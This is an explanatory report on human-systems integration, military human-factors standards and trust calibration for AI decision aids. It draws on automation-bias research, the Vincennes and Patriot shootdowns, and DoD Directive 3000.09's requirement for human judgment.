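# Human-systems integration and military human-factors standards for AI decision aids

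## Human-systems integration and reliance on decision aids

Human-systems integration (HSI) is the engineering and management process by which an armed force fits a system to the people who will operate, maintain and support it. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, divides the work into seven domains: manpower (how many people a system needs), personnel (what aptitudes and experience they must have), training, human factors engineering, safety and occupational health, force protection and survivability, and habitability. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* web page takes this list from DoD Instruction 5000.95, the department's HSI policy. According to the page, the process aims to improve the performance of the total system, including its people, and to lower the cost of owning it.

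The US Army was among the first to organize this work, starting a program named MANPRINT in 1986, and the rest of the Defense Department and other countries' forces followed. In *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, Schwartz, Handley and colleagues warn against confusing HSI with human factors engineering, the domain concerned with designing equipment, software and tasks around human abilities and limits. They put the use of automation and decision aids in that domain, but the other domains still matter to an aid. Manpower, for example, is affected if a program buys software to rank targets and then halves the staff who check the rankings, and a better screen may not make up for the lost staff.

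A decision aid is a system that informs, recommends or ranks options while a person makes the decision. For example, software may label a radar track hostile or friendly and leave an officer to decide whether to fire. US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes is present but exercises little judgment. Can requirements on equipment secure the judgment the policy calls for? A requirement here is a binding statement in a contract or specification that somebody can verify.

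### How a standard comes to bind a contractor

A military standard binds a contractor only when the government cites it in a contract, and only in the parts the contract adopts. In MIL-STD-46855A, which covers the human engineering work a contractor does during development, the Department of Defense expects each program to tailor the requirements to its own needs and phase. To do this, the program office selects, changes or removes requirements, then puts the paragraphs it wants, sometimes single sentences, into the contract.

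The industry standard for HSI, SAE International's *SAE6906 Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2019), also calls for tailoring by contract phase and program complexity. It covers the prime contractor and subcontractors but not the government's own HSI activities. If the program office never asked how users would catch the aid's errors, that lapse is the government's, and a contractor can comply fully with the standard without correcting it.

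The edition of a standard also matters, because two programs running at the same time can fall under different versions of it. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999) is revision F of MIL-STD-1472, the main US design standard for the human side of military equipment. Unless a contract specifies otherwise, the military documents that *Human Engineering* cites apply in the issues listed in an index named in the solicitation. SAE6906 defaults to the latest version of its companion documents unless the contract cites a particular revision. Document Center's *MIL-STD-1472 › Human Engineering*, a catalogue entry, lists revision H, of September 2020, as current.

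In US military standards, "shall" marks a binding provision, while "should" and "may" mark optional ones. A provision that a decision aid display its confidence is therefore binding only if it uses "shall" and was kept during tailoring.

Someone then has to inspect or test the system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement, *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, recommends that qualified practitioners verify compliance with the requirements in their field. Some requirements are easy to verify. For example, MIL-STD-1472F sets minimum edge-to-edge distances between controls, which an inspector can check with a ruler. It is much harder to verify whether an officer will notice a wrong recommendation, because that depends on the officer, the case and the time of night as well as the panel.

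### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*. They define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that a human or machine agent will help achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior of using the automation. They separate the two because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, and workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on automation.

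Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. For a decision aid in service, trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on the aid matches how well it performs in the current conditions, and most of the difficulty comes from this dependence on conditions.

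In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and a Honeywell researcher, set out the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for what happens when calibration fails. Misuse is over-reliance on automation. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

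Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and in particular to designers who ignore how rare the event to be detected is. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real threats and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless contacts, and one contact in a thousand is a threat. Out of 100,000 contacts, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats and 999 harmless contacts, so about ten alarms in eleven will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms is right that most are false, but will also ignore the real ones.

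"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines its fourth term, abuse, as designers and managers automating functions without due regard for human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. The engineering remedy is function allocation, the explicit division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and machines.

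### A worked example

Suppose an aid is right in 90% of routine cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while an officer working alone is right in 75% of each. The two kinds of case are equally common.

| What the officer does | Routine cases | Unfamiliar cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never follows the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows it only in routine cases | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

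Officers are equally accurate whether they always follow the aid or never follow it. The 7.5-point gain comes from relying on it in only one of the two kinds of case. An officer who knows only that the aid is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average but gains nothing, because they cannot tell from that average when to prefer the aid's answer to their own.

This officer lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or mode of the system, or to a particular moment and context. Someone with low resolution may sense that the aid does worse on unfamiliar cases but adjust their trust far too little.

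The 82.5% figure depends on a large assumption, that the officer can always tell the two kinds of case apart. Let *q* be the chance that the officer sorts a case correctly, the same for both kinds. Overall accuracy is then 67.5% plus 15 points times *q*. This gives 82.5% if sorting is perfect, but only 75%, the same as the officer alone, if sorting is no better than chance. If the officer sorts worse than chance, perhaps because the aid looks most convincing where it is least accurate, overall accuracy falls below what either the officer or the aid would achieve alone.

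A designer who wants the extra 7.5 points therefore has to help the officer recognize unfamiliar cases. Raising or lowering the officer's general trust in the aid does not help the officer tell those cases from familiar ones.

### Automation bias

The example also assumes that an officer who could spot a bad recommendation would act on it. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier gave reasons to doubt this in their work on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation without adequate checking. This bias produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence from other sources.

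*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt six times and a wrong prompt six times. The students with the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

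Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unprompted events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, an over-reliance rate (the share of an aid's wrong recommendations that the user accepts) of about 65%. Only one participant followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23.1% followed all six. The aided students responded correctly to an average of 83.03 of the 88 events on which the aid was right, so their under-reliance rate (the share of right recommendations that the user rejects) almost certainly did not exceed 6%.

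When Skitka questioned the students afterwards, they estimated that the aid prompted them reliably about 81% of the time and that its directives were right about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94% for both. The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, and even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Gullibility alone therefore does not explain their behavior, and a trust questionnaire would have rated them as slightly too skeptical.

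Over all 100 events, the NASA report gives the aided group 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal account of this work, reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. By subtraction, the aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it did not. If those rates held steady, the aid would give no net benefit once it failed on roughly one event in five. The rates would probably change, since people who meet more failures tend to trust an aid less, but the arithmetic shows how much an aid's value depends on the mix of cases it meets, which may be different in war than in peacetime trials.

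The participants were students on a desktop simulator, and the joystick task demanded constant attention, so looking at the gauges took attention away from it. Trained officers with lives at stake may check more. Skitka also asks whether people who make commission errors fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and give it less weight. Making the gauges easier to read would help in the first case but might not in the second.

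Researchers now apply the same concepts to AI. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a recent conference paper, treats calibrating trust in AI agents under time pressure as a central human-factors challenge and frames it using work by Lee and See and by Parasuraman and Riley.

### Workload

Checking a decision aid takes effort, and people have a limited amount to give. Workload is the mental, physical and time demand of a task relative to what the person has available. In Skitka's study, students with the aid found the task as difficult and reported as much effort as students without it, although buyers of automation usually expect it to reduce workload. The students with the aid also did not do significantly better at the joystick task, as they might have if the aid had freed some of their attention.

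Workload also changes the result of the worked example. Out of 1,000 cases, an officer who sorts perfectly should follow the aid on the 500 routine ones and work through the 500 unfamiliar ones alone. If the officer has time to work through only 200 of the unfamiliar cases and accepts the aid's answer on the other 300, the score falls from 82.5% to 78%. More than half the benefit is lost through lack of time, even though the officer's trust is as well calibrated as before.

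The standards address workload. Under a general clause in MIL-STD-1472F, a design's demands on operators in workload, accuracy, time and mental processing "shall not exceed operator capabilities". *MIL-STD-46855A* has contractors analyze the probability and severity of human error in critical tasks, the potential for recovering from it, and the workload and attention problems that arise when tasks run at the same time. The design clause is worded as a requirement, but it gives no figure for how much an operator can handle. If a contractor and a program office disagree about whether an officer has time to check an aid's answers, the clause alone will not settle it. They need a test in which the aid gives some wrong answers and the officer is as busy as on a real watch.

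## Early standards and the Aegis and Patriot failures, 1968 to 2008

MIL-STD-1472 grew out of the missile programs of the 1950s. Chaikin (1978), in *Human Engineering Design Criteria*, traces it to an August 1957 Air Force document on missile equipment and to Army criteria for the Pershing missile. By the mid-1960s each service had its own rules, and a 1965 study that Chaikin co-wrote proposed merging the Army's and the Air Force's. The first edition, dated 9 February 1968, ran to 175 pages and replaced four earlier standards (Defense Department, 1968).

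Most of the standard concerns things an inspector can see or measure. Revision D (1989) requires that a clockwise turn of a knob raise the reading on a dial, and that one full turn of a coarse-setting knob move the pointer about 150 mm. Other sections cover labels, seats, ladders, noise, lighting and the size of the openings technicians reach through to get to parts. Tables give designers the users' body dimensions and strength. Chaikin records that notices issued in 1976 and 1978 added data on women, whom the earlier editions had largely left out.

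Many of the numbers had little evidence behind them. Chaikin traced the control dimensions in revision B (1974) to a 1956 design guide, whose writers warned in capital letters that most of their values came from their own judgment and observation. Revision B turned those recommendations into requirements almost unchanged. Chaikin advised enforcing them with judgment. If the limit on a control force is 30 pounds, a program should accept 31 rather than order a redesign. Woodson and Coburn checked for the Army whether each "shall" in the sections on controls and displays was defensible. In *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Modern Control/Display Components and Standard Parts* (1980), they concluded that most of the limits on manual controls were estimates drawn from the hardware of the day.

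A standard could address trust in decision aids even though there is no agreed figure for how much over-reliance is acceptable. The department made the limits on knobs and pedals binding despite much the same weakness.

### The general requirements

The standard puts its broader requirements in a short section before the detailed ones. Revision D, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1989), already required designs to keep workload and "mental processing" within operators' capabilities. It also required the design to reflect the "allocation of functions to personnel, equipment and personnel-equipment combinations", which was meant to achieve precision, speed, safety, reliability and cost-effectiveness, and to minimize the number of operators and the skill they needed.

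This last purpose can conflict with the goal of having the operator exercise judgment, because a contractor can satisfy it by giving the difficult part of a task to the computer and leaving a less experienced person to watch. The clause sets no priority between cheaper crews and safer decisions, so the program office has to choose.

Lockheed Missiles & Space Company's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1995) gives an idea of how such clauses fared in practice. The company's human-factors group used this checklist daily to judge equipment against revision D. It devotes many pages to the detailed requirements, with separate boxes for such things as the length, tip and color of a pointer. The general requirements, which the evaluator fills in last, take up eleven lines, including one for function allocation. Workload has no line of its own because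 it falls under "Objectives".

Revision D has no general clause on automation, but one had appeared by revision F, in 1999. There the Department of Defense requires designers to keep the operator "in command, involved in ongoing operations, and appropriately informed", whatever the level of automation. Automated functions must be predictable, and the operator must be able to override them in an emergency. As written, these requirements are close to what a policy on human judgment would need. However, the clause gives no test for being "involved", and an operator may be able to override a function without any way of knowing when to do so.

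Revision F did little for software more generally. According to its foreword, the committee only corrected errors in the section on user-computer interfaces, because more detail would have limited software designers. If the bookseller Menrva Books (2012) describes the standard correctly, nobody had reviewed it thoroughly since the late 1980s. By that account, revision E in 1996 mostly changed the typeface, and revision F mainly moved the body-dimension data to a handbook.

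### How binding the rules were

The companion document on the contractor's human engineering work began in the late 1960s as a military specification, MIL-H-46855. According to PPI's catalogue entry for revision B, *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1979), the contractor analyzes certain tasks further, including those that reflect possible unsafe practices, only with the procuring office's approval.

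The Air Force went further for its long-range missiles. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program for Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Systems* (1986) made function allocation a numbered task for the contractor, although each numbered task applied only if the program selected it. It treated a human task as critical if the equipment demanded performance near the limits of human ability and so contributed to a result such as inadvertent weapon firing.

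The department reissued MIL-H-46855 as a full military standard on 26 May 1994. Thirty-four days later, Defense Secretary William Perry restricted the use of military standards. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), required programs to buy by performance specification, which sets the result and leaves the design to the contractor. If that was impracticable, they were to use a commercial standard. They could use a military standard only as a last resort, with a waiver from the official who approved the program's move from one phase to the next. Management standards were to serve "for guidance only".

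By 1999 the 46855 document was a handbook, and it remained one until the department made it a standard again in 2011. SAI Global's *Human Engineering Program* (1999), a catalogue entry for the handbook, lists "general guidelines" and "detailed guidelines" where older versions had requirements. The design standard remained a standard, but citing it required more paperwork than before. McNally (1998), an Air Force lieutenant colonel writing in an acquisition journal, supported Perry's aim but thought officials had been overzealous in carrying it out. According to *Canceling Policy Requirements for Waivers to Cite Military Detail Specifications* (2012), an article for Army developers, the department dropped the waiver rule for detail specifications and process standards in October 2004.

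So for about a decade, a program office that wanted to bind a contractor to human-factors work had to write more of the requirements itself. Perry's preference for specifying results rather than designs might have suited decision aids. A contract could have required crews to correctly identify a given share of aircraft, including some that the aid mislabeled, without specifying the screen design. The program office would still have had to think of that requirement and pay for the test.

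In 1980 the retired generals Walter Kerwin and George Blanchard warned the Army, in *Man/Machine Interface: A Growing Crisis*, that it was buying equipment its soldiers would struggle to operate and maintain. The Army's MANPRINT ("manpower and personnel integration") program, which began in 1986, worked on the government's side of the contract, requiring Army programs to consider most of today's HSI domains together before fixing a design. The Patriot air defense system was already reaching units when MANPRINT began, so the program's specialists could influence only its upgrades.

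### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and his team could compare the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded.

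The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis detected the airliner almost at once. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily the whole time, and its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, sent a civilian code.

A sailor responsible for identification reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty's explanation was that the sailor had left his interrogating equipment set to the range of the airfield as the airliner flew away from it, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. An officer told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but it remained labeled an F-14. In the last minute or so, the captain heard reports that the aircraft was descending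 and speeding up towards the ship. Shortly before the launch, the crew believed it was at about 7,800 feet and descending, when it was near 12,000 feet and climbing.

The ship broadcast warnings, but the airliner did not reply. Fogarty calculated that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew expected an attack, they fitted new information to that expectation.

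The equipment also had a classic display problem. The captain's large screens showed a symbol for each aircraft and its heading, but not its altitude. To learn the altitude, an operator had to read a number on a small separate display, and to learn whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to compare that number with an earlier one. Under a clause in revision F, designers must present information in a directly usable form and avoid making the operator compute or interpolate. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry but asked for more human engineering of the Aegis displays so that a captain could pick out vital data quickly.

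### What TADMUS tried

The Navy responded with a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which started around 1990 and had one branch for training and another for displays. The training researchers, whose work Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998), tried exposing teams to stress in graded steps, teaching members each other's jobs and coaching leaders to run better debriefings. These methods fairly directly address the failure on the *Vincennes*, where the wrong altitude passed from one person to another and nobody with the right number corrected it.

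The display researchers started from studies of how experienced officers decide. These officers rarely list options and score them. They recognize a situation as a familiar type or, if the evidence does not fit one, build a story that explains it. The prototype therefore plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so that officers could see a climb directly. It also showed the evidence for and against an assessment side by side, which was meant to help officers notice evidence they had left out of their story.

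Morrison, Kelly and Hutchins tested a prototype decision support system in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996). Eight teams of experienced officers worked through simulated scenarios using their usual system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, teams exchanged fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

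Eight teams is a small sample, although the participants were expert officers, who are harder to recruit than students. A bigger limitation is that two of the three gains concern contacts that mattered or threatened the ship. The crew of the *Vincennes* needed help to avoid firing on a harmless aircraft, and a crew that takes more defensive actions is not necessarily better at that. A test of that ability would also have to count mistaken engagements.

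### The Patriot fratricides, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each radar track by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself at tracks that meet its criteria, unless the crew stops it. The automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile may leave the crew only seconds to react.

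During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a separate incident, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after his instruments indicated that a hostile radar had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt.

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004 in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. The crew interrogated the track electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery was operating alone, without its normal communications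 with battalion headquarters, so nobody with more information could correct the crew. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed the missile was heading towards them.

The British board found that the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course if the crew had delayed firing.

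The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, reconstructs it in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire without human action. On 2 April the computer labeled a track as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently as preparation, while the staff worked out what the track was. One battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as its launchers were ready. The order was the human action that standby required, but the officer who gave it did not understand that it amounted to permission to shoot.

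The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 summary report. The system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight confirmed successes and one probable success. It also found three shortcomings. The electronic identification system performed poorly, as earlier exercises had shown. Air defense units did not share enough information to give anyone a full picture. And Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit this war, although they suited heavy missile attacks, in which crews needed a largely automatic system that they trusted. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

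Its figures show how poorly the design suited the conditions. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. At that ratio, a computer that mistook just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would report as many false missiles as real ones. The comparison is rough, since some sorties never came near a Patriot radar and others passed several. Parasuraman and Riley described the same problem of rare threats, but a Patriot crew had no time to learn to ignore the alarms. Of the 11 targets that Patriot units are known to have destroyed or engaged, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

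### Crews who could not judge the automation

After the war the Army asked John Hawley to study the human factors in the Patriot failures. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot during its development. The general who commissioned the work worried that operators lacked vigilance, did not take in what their displays showed and trusted the automation absolutely.

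Hawley agreed, but he traced the cause past the crews to the system's design and the Army's training. The fullest of his several publications on the subject is *Patriot Wars* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security. He criticizes what he calls "undisciplined automation", in which engineers automated whatever they could and left soldiers to supervise it, with little analysis of whether anybody could do that job. He also faults the Army for drilling crews in fixed routines, which are adequate only when the system is right, and for rotating people out before they could become expert. The crews were learning less, even though they needed more knowledge to take over from a wrong computer in less than a minute than to operate the system by hand.

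He also reports that misclassified tracks had turned up in testing well before the war. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews in Iraq had received little useful warning of it. Operators can calibrate their trust in an aid only if they have some information about when it fails, and the Army did not pass on the information it had. Even without a change to the screen, the crews would have learned more from a briefing on which friendly flight paths the computer tended to confuse with missiles than from years of uneventful drills.

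Hawley had an insider's interest, and he gave his explanation after the event, when it is easy to see which warnings mattered. But the British board and the Defense Science Board separately reached much the same view of the training.

### Whether one remedy fits both

People often cite the *Vincennes* and Patriot together as warnings about automation. The failures were quite different.

| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | Hornet, 2003 |
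|---|---|---|---|
| What the system indicated | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile |
| What the crew believed | A descending fighter | An anti-radiation missile | A possible ballistic missile |
| How the launch came about | The captain authorized it | The crew fired | The battery fired automatically once its launchers were ready |

On the *Vincennes*, Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. A plot of altitude over time would have shown the captain the climb. The same plot would have been less helpful to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the computer had mislabeled the aircraft and the display accurately showed that label. MIL-STD-1472F requires that a display failure be immediately apparent to the operator, but this requirement does not cover a working display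 that shows a wrong label.

Advice about trust also differs between the two cases. Patriot crews needed to doubt the computer more, but learning to doubt Aegis might have made the *Vincennes* crew even quicker to dismiss the civilian code. Both crews needed a reason to doubt the particular identification they were acting on, which is the specificity that Lee and See describe.

Misreading and deference partly overlap in these cases. The *Vincennes* crew's error began when they too readily accepted a reading from their own identification equipment. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado did check the computer's label by asking the aircraft to identify itself, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the label. Unlike Skitka's students, they had no instrument they knew to be accurate and no link to anyone with better information, so it is hard to know how much of their decision was automation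 bias and how much was a fair reading of bad evidence. Better communications might have saved the Tornado even if the crew's attitude to automation had been the same. The Hornet case calls for a different remedy, an interface that makes clear what "ready" will do in automatic mode.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a paper by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can run with different amounts of automation, and the paper attributes much of the difference in how they are used to the organizations. In its account, the Army leaned towards the automatic modes and taught crews to trust them, while the Navy gave more weight to human judgment. A ship's captain sets in advance what Aegis may do by itself and under what conditions,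 and the crew trains and certifies together on those settings. The paper concludes that doctrine, training and certification, not only design, affect automation bias, and that organizations can use similar technology in very different ways.

The comparison is useful, but it cannot isolate the effect of doctrine. A cruiser has a large, senior crew and a captain nearby, while a Patriot battery may have a young lieutenant at the console. Engagements are also too rare to give a meaningful error rate for either service. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, so the Navy's current habits partly reflect what it learned from that incident. In December 2024, a month after the paper appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived.

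If the CSET paper is even partly right, the equipment contract alone cannot ensure good judgment. The captain's advance settings are a form of function allocation, and the Navy makes that allocation on the ship, long after the contractor has delivered the equipment. The contract can require settings that a captain can understand and change, but providing a crew that knows how to choose them depends on the training and personnel side of HSI, which MANPRINT brought under the same program as the hardware.

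## What US policy says about human judgment, 2012 to 2026

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), on 25 January 2023. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that "the core of the directive remains unchanged."

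The directive binds the department's armed services, commands and agencies. It binds a contractor only if a program office rewrites its clauses as contract requirements. Some of the clauses would work well as requirements, but the well-known phrase about human judgment would not.

### What the phrase covers

The central clause requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because the design only has to allow judgment, a system can comply even if its operator approves every target without checking it, provided the design gave the operator a fair chance to check.

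A commander can also exercise this judgment hours before a weapon fires. Many people, including some in the US military, have read the policy more strictly. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said it required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong". The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how officials may approve such weapons.

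When nobody approves each target, limits on the weapon have to keep it within the conditions the commander considered beforehand. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. For example, a commander who releases a munition over one stretch of road for 20 minutes has judged what is likely to be on that road in that time. That judgment is of little use if the weapon flies ten miles away.

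The directive has no equivalent rule for advice. If a flight path is unlike any the developers tested, no clause expressly requires the decision aid to alert the operator. In the earlier worked example, the officer gained from the aid only by recognizing such cases.

### Why "appropriate" has no definition

The directive's glossary has 17 entries, including "operator" and "state transition matrix", but none for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't explain the omission, but the US government did in an August 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper described "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. The United States has also kept the word "judgment" rather than adopt "meaningful human control", the term used in NATO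 research and UN debate.

Under the directive, the department likewise ties a weapon's safeguards, interfaces and controls to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a system that could hit an airliner needs more of them than one that could only hit a drone. The time available for checking also varies, from about a minute for the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado to possibly days for officers planning an air strike. A single rule on how much checking is enough would be impossible for the crew to follow or far too lax for the planners.

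Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the department had again left the phrase unexplained.

The 2018 explanation addresses only part of this complaint. It gives a good reason not to set one level of human judgment for every weapon, but that doesn't justify leaving the level open for a particular weapon. Every bridge has a load limit, even though the limit varies from bridge to bridge. The department could keep the directive's wording and still require each program to specify in writing what judgment its operators must be able to exercise, with what information and in how much time.

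The 2023 text partly addresses this. It directs the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the department's AI ethical principles. One of those principles calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so testable requirements for it would come close to defining the phrase. The directive sets no deadline for the work.

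### The clauses a designer can use

Under the general phrase are several clauses that are effectively human-factors requirements, though they aren't labeled that way. To let operators make informed decisions about targets, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained nearly the same list, but called for "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback.

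The revision added an example of how an interface can be made understandable, which is to clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This shows the operator the function allocation on the screen. A program could test at low cost for the kind of confusion over "ready" that led to the Hornet shootdown by putting trained operators in front of the console in each mode, asking them what the system will do next, and counting the wrong answers.

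The clause on status feedback would have helped the Tornado crew less, because their display was working properly. A contractor could satisfy the clause by displaying the mode, sensor health and the current label, without showing how often such labels are wrong.

Another addition in 2023 calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, this means that relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology, not that the technology must provide explanations. Those personnel might be engineers or test staff, so the clause does not guarantee that the operator will get an explanation.

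The services must certify that operators have learned enough about a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures to exercise the required judgment. They must also review training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand the capabilities and limitations of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions. These requirements are the closest the directive comes to addressing trust calibration. The Army's failure to warn Patriot crews properly about misclassified tracks would be hard to reconcile with them. Still, a crew that knows the system has limitations can fail to recognize that a particular track is misclassified.

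The directive's testing provisions are mostly about the machine. The department must test its systems in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, check that any AI is robust according to its design requirements, and retest systems after software changes. The directive does not require a trial in which the aid gives wrong answers to a busy crew. Neither workload nor automation bias appears in its clauses or glossary.

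A tester could nevertheless find a basis for such a trial in the glossary. The department counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of system failure, and the services must minimize the probability and consequences of failure. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. If a crew fires at a friendly aircraft because it accepted a bad label, that is an unintended engagement. A program could therefore measure how often its crews accept bad labels and set a limit, although nothing requires it to.

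### Which decision aids it covers

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems "that are not weapon systems". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered cyber systems. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most for decision aids, but no such explanation accompanies it.

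US policy clearly covers an aid built into a weapon. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The definition expressly includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritize selected targets.

Planning software at a headquarters is harder to classify. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which is a weapon together with the related equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient. Software that proposes targets for the next day's strikes, which several units will fly with their own aircraft, probably falls outside this definition. A lawyer could argue that the software is related equipment, and the directive does not settle the point.

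| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher software that labels and ranks tracks for an operator, who selects the target | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| The same launcher in a supervised automatic mode, defending a staffed base against missiles | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No |
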